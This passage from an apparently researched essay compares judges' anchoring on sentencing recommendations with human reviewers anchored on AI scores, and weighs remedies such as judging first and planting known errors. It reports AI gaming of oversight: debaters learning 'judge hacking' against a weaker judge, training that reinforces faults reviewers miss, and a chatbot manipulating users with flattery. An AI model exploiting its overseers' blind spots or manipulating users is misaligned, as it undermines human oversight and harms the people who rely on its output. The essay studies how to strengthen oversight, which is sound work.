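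*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases that one AI judge had confidently got wrong according to the answer key. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three leading language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the key's answers may themselves be wrong, since so many strong models disagreed with them. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed AI judges a made-up score from a supposed earlier round, without telling them it was random. The paper's subtitle suggests that an earlier score may also influence an AI judge.

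Errors that survive review can enter training, because developers commonly use human scores to teach a model which answers to produce. Suppose an AI grader gives confident-sounding answers 3 points too many and reviewers' w is 0.4. The final scores for those answers are then 1.2 points too high, and training on them makes a confident tone more common whether or not the answers are right. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop, in which training reinforces the results of weak oversight. The size of the effect would depend on how consistently the grader makes the same error, because random errors would largely cancel out over many examples.

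### What if the AI is usually right?

If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, leaning on it reduces the average error. Let A and R be the average squared errors of the AI and the reviewer. If their errors are independent and neither leans high or low, then:

average squared error of the final score = w² × A + (1 − w)² × R

This is smallest at the justified weight given earlier:

w = R / (R + A)

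Suppose the reviewer is typically off by 2 points and the AI by 1, so R is 4 and A is 1. The best weight on the AI is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, which gives an average squared error of 0.8. A reviewer who uses w = 0.4 has an average squared error of 1.6, worse than the 1.0 they would get by copying the AI. On this view, the reviewer who wrongly passed the answer in the example may have followed a sensible policy and been unlucky, or may have trusted the AI too little.

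The human studies strongly support this argument. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study would have done better by copying the model. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teaching staff who classified exam questions were right only 29.4 percent of the time when they disagreed with the AI. As models improve, the best weight to give their scores rises.

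However, the formula holds only if the errors are independent. If the AI and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, the reviewer's score adds less. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would raise the best weight on the AI to 1, so the reviewer's own reading would add nothing. Relying more on the AI would then be right, but the human check would be a formality.

The weight on the AI that is best for one reviewer is also too high for a panel. With nine reviewers whose own errors are independent, averaging reduces R from 4 to 4 / 9 = 0.44, and the best weight falls to 0.44 / (0.44 + 1) = 0.31. If each reviewer uses 0.8, the best weight for one reviewer alone, the panel loses most of the benefit of having nine reviewers. Its average squared error is about 0.66, more than twice the 0.31 it could achieve.

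Average error also treats all mistakes of the same size alike. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are dangerous, and the AI passes all 1,000, so it is right 98 percent of the time. An unaided reviewer catches 12 of the dangerous outputs but wrongly rejects 42 safe ones, and so is right 95 percent of the time. Copying the AI would cut the reviewer's mistakes from 50 to 20, but it would let through all the dangerous outputs. The unaided review is better if missing a dangerous output is more than 42 / 12 = 3.5 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that high accuracy alone doesn't make an AI system useful for auditing other AI systems, because it also has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

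One solution would be to rely on the AI by default and ask people to decide the cases it is likely to get wrong. Jain and colleagues did this with some success. The AI alone was right about 87.7 percent of the sentences. When people decided the sentences on which its confidence was low, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent, or 91.3 percent if they could see its evidence. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points from a similar method. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of their questions, and its confidence did little to identify those questions. On the questions about deception, where an overseer would most want to find errors, its confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

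### Six predictions

The court evidence suggests the following predictions about reviewers who see an AI's score first and could judge the output themselves with some effort. The confidence levels are informal.

1. A wrong AI score will move reviewers' scores by between a fifth and three-fifths of the error on average. Maryland's mistaken ranges moved drug and violent sentences by roughly a fifth to a half of the error, and the law students in Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment had anchoring indices of 0.28 and 0.38. Confidence is high that reviewers will neither ignore the score nor simply copy it, and moderate that the average will fall in this range. The estimates for the Greek teachers and the pathologists do.

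2. Reviewers will lean less on the AI for kinds of output they judge often, but general experience will make little difference. Mistaken ranges had no detectable effect on Maryland's property cases, which judges knew well, while years on the bench did little to protect judges in the vignettes. Confidence is low, because drug cases were also familiar and mistakes did affect those. Jain and colleagues' raters became more accurate with practice, from 75.1 to 82.7 percent without help. But the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, then made them significantly less accurate on the hard sentences. They evidently still leaned on it, and the better their own judgment became, the more this cost them.

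3. A score that is too generous will pull reviewers about as much as one that is too harsh. Among Maryland's violent cases settled by plea, a mistaken month changed the sentence by about 14 days in either direction. Confidence is low, because across all violent cases judges appeared to follow mistakenly lenient ranges more closely. Even an equal pull could have unequal consequences. An output that wrongly passes may reach users or become a training example, while one that wrongly fails may just get another review. Researchers could test the prediction by adding 2 points to some AI scores and subtracting 2 from others.

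4. Reviewers who see an exact score, such as 8, will agree with one another more than reviewers who see a range, such as 7 to 9. In China, exact recommendations from prosecutors had a different effect on sentences from ranges and seemed to leave judges less room. Confidence is moderate for agreement and low for any difference in the average score. Chinese prosecutors chose when to be exact, whereas an experimenter can choose at random who sees a range.

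5. A heavier workload will increase reliance on the AI when checking an output takes time, and will have little effect when the reviewer has nothing to check. U.S. appeal courts overturned about a third fewer civil decisions after a surge in their caseloads, although no court study has measured how workload changes pass-through. Time limits made no clear difference when people guessed the answers to general-knowledge questions. Confidence is moderate in the direction and low in the size. In support, Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that cognitive load makes automation bias worse.

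6. When two AI systems give very different scores, the average final score will fall between them, but reviewers will disagree with one another more. This is what happened when the prosecution and defence made demands that were far apart in Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment. Confidence is moderate, because that experiment was large and preregistered but used students. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who read AI arguments for both answers moved less toward the model's preferred answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. They were no more accurate overall.

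### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Many reviewers can only approve or reject, so a recommendation can't shift their answer partway, as it can with a score. The bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah are therefore a better guide to how these reviewers will behave than sentencing decisions are. In those bail cases, a recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by only about six percentage points. But the judges did not face dozens of nearly identical requests in an hour, so their decisions provide little evidence about habituation.

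A judge is also usually at least as qualified to choose a sentence as the person who recommends one, but reviewers in scalable oversight may know much less than the AI. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants without help were right 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A reviewer in this position can barely form an "own score", and the best weight on the AI is close to 1. The court evidence doesn't show how to supervise an adviser whose work the supervisor can't judge.

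The most worrying difference is that developers may train an AI on its reviewers' approval. Some probation officers also write what they think the judge wants, but training can test vast numbers of outputs and reinforce whatever scores well, including faults that reviewers tend to miss. Maryland's errors were accidents, unrelated to what a judge would notice, so estimates from courts may be too low for an AI trained this way. Carro and colleagues call exploiting a judge's weaknesses "judge hacking", and cite work by Wells and others in which AI debaters learned to do it to a weaker AI judge. They also cite work by Kenton and others in which training through debate reduced judge hacking compared with a standard method, so the problem may be partly avoidable.

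Finally, judges often give public reasons, and defendants can often appeal. A reviewer may leave only a score, and nobody represents the users a bad output might harm. An error that gets past the reviewer therefore has fewer chances to be corrected than one in Maryland, where parole boards undid some of the effect of the mistaken ranges. But the lack of an appeal also removes one reason to follow the recommendation. A federal judge has to explain a sentence outside the guideline range, while a reviewer who rejects an AI's score may face no consequences. That could make reviewers more independent than judges, unless their employer treats disagreement with the AI as a sign of poor work.

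## Which procedures weaken the pull of a recommendation?

A court or an AI company that worries about anchoring can change when people see the number, what they see alongside it, or how much time and motivation they have to check it. A good remedy makes people follow wrong advice less without making them ignore right advice, so a test should measure both. Few do, and the tests cover different people and conditions:

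| Remedy | Tested on professionals? | Tested under time pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the number | Yes, doctors | Yes, lay people |
| Considering reasons against it | Yes, car experts and judges | No |
| Giving written reasons | No | No |
| Adding a second number | Law students only | No |
| A range instead of a point | Only in court records | No |
| A description instead of a verdict | Yes, clinicians | No |
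| Warnings | Yes, judges | No |
| Rewards for accuracy | No | Yes, lay people charged for time |
| More time per case | No | Yes, lay people |
| Fewer cases | Yes, judges | No |
| Planted errors | Yes, people with teaching experience | No |

As far as we know, nobody has tested any of these remedies on professionals working against a clock.

### Judging before seeing the number

Bennett, the federal judge who blames anchoring for the guidelines' continuing influence, proposes reordering the presentence report. In the more than 3,500 reports Bennett had read, the guideline calculation came before most of the other factors a judge must weigh. Under the proposal, the judge reads about those other factors first and writes down a tentative sentencing range. The report then gives other numbers, such as the average sentence for the offence locally and nationally, how often and how far judges depart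 from the guidelines for it, the average sentence before the guidelines existed, and reoffending rates. The guideline range comes last, and the judge then decides how much to adjust the tentative range.

If selective accessibility is right, having judges choose a figure before they see the recommended range should help, because they would review the whole file before any number made some facts easier to recall. It would also show them how far the range moves them. Bennett cites research by Wilson and others that people can correct a bias only if they know its direction and size. Judges are unlikely to notice these unaided. In one group of 36 judges, 35 placed themselves in the top half at avoiding racial prejudice.

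Bennett argues that any judge could ask for the new order without a change in the law. Although the Supreme Court called the range the "starting point" in *Gall*, Bennett says this governs the sentencing hearing, not how a judge prepares for it.

Nobody has tested the proposal. One weakness is that recent average sentences come from judges who had already seen the guideline range, so the averages partly reflect that range. If the range influenced judges less, a sentence could also depend more on which judge imposes it.

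The closest tests come from medicine. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start, while the other answered alone, then saw the AI's analysis and a summary of where it disagreed with them, and could revise. Doctors scored 85 percent with the AI first and 82 percent when they judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the AI, they scored 75 percent. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most directly affect a patient, those who judged first scored 8.9 points lower (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored 87 percent, so a procedure that made doctors rely on it less was likely to lower their scores.

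Judging first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions. It may have made the AI less independent, because doctors who judged first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. Agreement from an AI is falsely reassuring if the reviewer's answer influenced it, so the AI should finish its assessment before it receives the reviewer's.

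In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite situation, in which the AI got worse. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Participants read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but it was right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, then 60 percent, 50 percent and finally none.

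There is no sign that writing down an answer before seeing the AI's helped people resist its errors. In the last ten cases, where the AI was always wrong, people who judged first were right 52 percent of the time and agreed with the AI the other 48 percent. Those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 percent of the time. With 24 people in each group, this difference falls just short of statistical significance (p is roughly 0.09), so the order may not have mattered.

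Participants' unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable.

An organisation could hide the AI's score from reviewers and make their first answer final. Software would then combine the answer with the score, weighting each by its accuracy. This would prevent the score from anchoring reviewers, but it requires good estimates of how accurate the reviewers and the AI are. Reviewers would also miss anything they could have learned from the AI's reasons.

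### What a remedy does to good advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured how such procedures affected performance, both overall and when the advice was wrong. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used a cognitive forcing function, a design meant to stop people from quickly accepting an answer. They either answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The three designs did about equally well, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting.

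| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped a good deal when the AI was wrong but hardly changed accuracy overall, so it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, which lets us estimate the harm:

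accuracy with right advice = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy with wrong advice) / 0.75

This gives about 72 percent when the suggestion appeared immediately and 67 percent with forcing. Forcing therefore improved results by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and reduced them by about 5 when it was right.

If those effects stayed the same with other AI systems, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than 5 / (19 + 5) = 21 percent of the time. If the AI was wrong 5 percent of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 19 = 3.8 points. It could still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The estimate is rough because a small error in the overall figures would change the 5-point loss noticeably.

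Participants also found the forcing designs more complex to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says more generally that people often find the designs that best reduce overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. A reviewer who dislikes a procedure may look for a way around it.

The size of the loss probably depends on how experienced the reviewer is. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which novices tended to follow poor advice too readily and experts to discount even superior advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. A remedy that helps online workers could therefore make senior specialists less accurate.

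### Reasons against the number, and reasons for agreeing

If an anchor makes supporting facts easier to recall, deliberately searching for opposing facts should restore some balance. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on car experts, who considered a suggested value for a car before giving their own estimate. They concluded that considering the opposite compensates for this selective accessibility. Both the general meta-analysis and the preregistered *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also found weaker anchoring with debiasing (attempts to reduce a bias).

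Overall, the metastudy's results fit selective accessibility poorly, so considering the opposite may work for some other reason, perhaps because it makes people think of another number.

Evidence on judges is limited. Having to give reasons for and against reduced bias only slightly among 239 professional judges in Sweden and not at all among 372 lay judges. They were deciding how much an eyewitness's earlier conviction mattered, which did not involve a number. The technique also has a drawback when the recommendation is sound, because a reviewer who must find objections to every recommendation will find some that seem convincing.

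A related remedy is to require written reasons for agreeing with a recommendation as well as for departing from it. In the U.S. federal courts and in Kentucky's bail system, agreeing takes less explanation than departing, and this requirement would remove that advantage. But someone who has already seen the number might just look for more facts that support it, and a hurried reviewer could paste in the same sentence every time.

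We know of no experiment that compares the two rules. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested something similar on 150 people, who planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulation such as flattery. People who saw no warning went along with the chatbot 71.7 percent of the time. In another group, a second AI displayed a warning when it detected manipulation, and the rate fell to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from either other rate. With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that writing did harm, but it gives no reason to think that writing helped.

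### A second number, or a vaguer one

A counter-anchor is a second number that pulls the other way. The best test is Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment with law students, in which a lower demand from the defence shortened the average sentence by about 18 months. In Orr and Guthrie's meta-analysis of negotiation experiments, which Bystranowski and colleagues cite, anchors also had less effect when other numbers were present, but the difference was not significant.

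A second number improves a decision only if it moves the decision closer to the right answer. If 100 months is the right sentence and the prosecutor demands 105, a counter-demand for 27 will probably move the sentence further from 100. In a passage quoted by Palo Alto University, Bystranowski and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers the average award in similar cases. An average is safer than a counter-demand because nobody with a stake in the case chose it.

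Some defendants in damages cases never offer a counter-anchor to the claimant's figure, because they fear that jurors will take a lower one as an admission of liability (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016). For AI outputs, a company could show reviewers a second model's score as a counter-anchor, but different models often make the same mistakes, and then both scores would pull the reviewer in the same wrong direction.

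Recommending a range instead of a single number probably does little to weaken anchoring. Guideline recommendations are already ranges, and Maryland's mistaken ranges still changed sentences. In the metastudy, an anchor's precision made little or no difference. A range can still usefully show reviewers how uncertain the AI's estimate is.

Replacing the recommendation with a description looks more promising. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

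In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people checked Gemini's sentences. Showing them only the AI's evidence avoided the harm that its full display caused when the AI was wrong, but left them about 7 percentage points less accurate when it was right.

### Warnings, training and rewards

General warnings seem to do little. Telling people about anchoring made no detectable difference in Röseler's replications, and judges who had just read that the law forbade any use of a settlement offer still moved toward it. Advance briefings in *AI Watchdog* reduced compliance to about 60 percent, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

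The warning that worked in that experiment appeared at the moment of manipulation and concerned a particular message. A company can give such warnings only if it can detect bad advice. The detector's output in the experiment matched the script about 80 percent of the time, and a reviewer may trust a mistaken warning just as readily as a mistaken score. Every decision the researchers counted followed an attempt at manipulation, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings also discouraged people from following good advice.

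Training in how to think about a case has a mixed record too. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on measures against anchoring on AI, cites a controlled trial by Sherbino and others that found cognitive forcing strategies ineffective at reducing diagnostic bias.

The evidence is mixed on whether rewards for accuracy weaken anchoring. The general meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, links incentives to weaker anchoring, while the preregistered metastudy found a small or null effect. In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis combined 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and found no discernible effect of financial incentives. The metastudy deserves more weight here than the general meta-analysis because it varied the incentives itself, whereas the meta-analysis compared paid and unpaid studies, which may differ in many other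 ways.

An employer has to know the right answer to reward it. If the employer instead rewards agreement with the AI, because agreement is easy to measure, the reward will strengthen the pull of its recommendations.

### More time and fewer cases

More time should help when the reviewer has something to check, as it seemed to in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment with false predictions. But reviewers can also use the time badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

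No organisation can give every case more time, so the saving depends on how well it chooses which cases get it. The same paper cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 outputs. One likely reason is that the second system gave better signals of which answers were doubtful. A few randomly chosen cases should also get extra time, because otherwise nobody will look closely at mistakes the AI rates as high-confidence.

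Giving each reviewer fewer cases may weaken the pull of a recommendation. In a study of Israeli small claims courts, judges did more work on each claim once their caseload fell, but the study didn't measure how closely they followed recommendations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people under pressure to review large amounts of AI research quickly will catch fewer of its mistakes, but offers no new test of this.

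Dividing the same work into smaller batches might help. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, people refused fewer of them later in a session. Suppose habituation caused the whole decline, and reviewers refuse 17 percent of dangerous commands in their first 50 prompts and 5 percent in the next 50. One person handling 100 prompts would then refuse 11 percent, while two people handling 50 each would refuse 17 percent. Most of the dangerous commands would still get through.

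### Planting known errors

An organisation can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in the material they review. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, did this with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, from 1 to 5, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons in view. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least 2 points. They told the participants to verify the AI's work and not copy it, but did not mention the planted errors.

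The raters also recorded how much they agreed with each AI score. When one of the 26 valid planted errors is paired at random with a sound score, there is a 77 percent chance that the raters agreed less with the planted error, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, seeing the AI's assessment reduced the raters' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The raters therefore seem to have benefited from good advice while remaining fairly suspicious of bad advice.

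Both results may be too favourable. The researcher who set the correct scores had read the AI's comments, which would make ratings that moved toward the AI look more accurate. Nobody scored the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. Dong and colleagues also kept only planted errors that a rater could verify from the video, and real errors may be harder to spot.

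A company can use planted errors to measure how much AI scores influence reviewers, as well as how closely reviewers are paying attention. If it adds 2 points to randomly chosen AI scores and reviewers' final scores rise by 0.8 points on average, pass-through is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. The company could repeat this on busy and quiet days to measure how workload changes pass-through, which no court study has done.

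Measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes takes a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches half of 20 planted errors, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, and with 100 it is still about 10. A company will therefore get a reliable rate for a team much sooner than for any one person. Reviewers also spend time on work that has no other use, and the company must remove every planted error before the scores reach users or training data. It is unclear whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful, because Dong and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without them.
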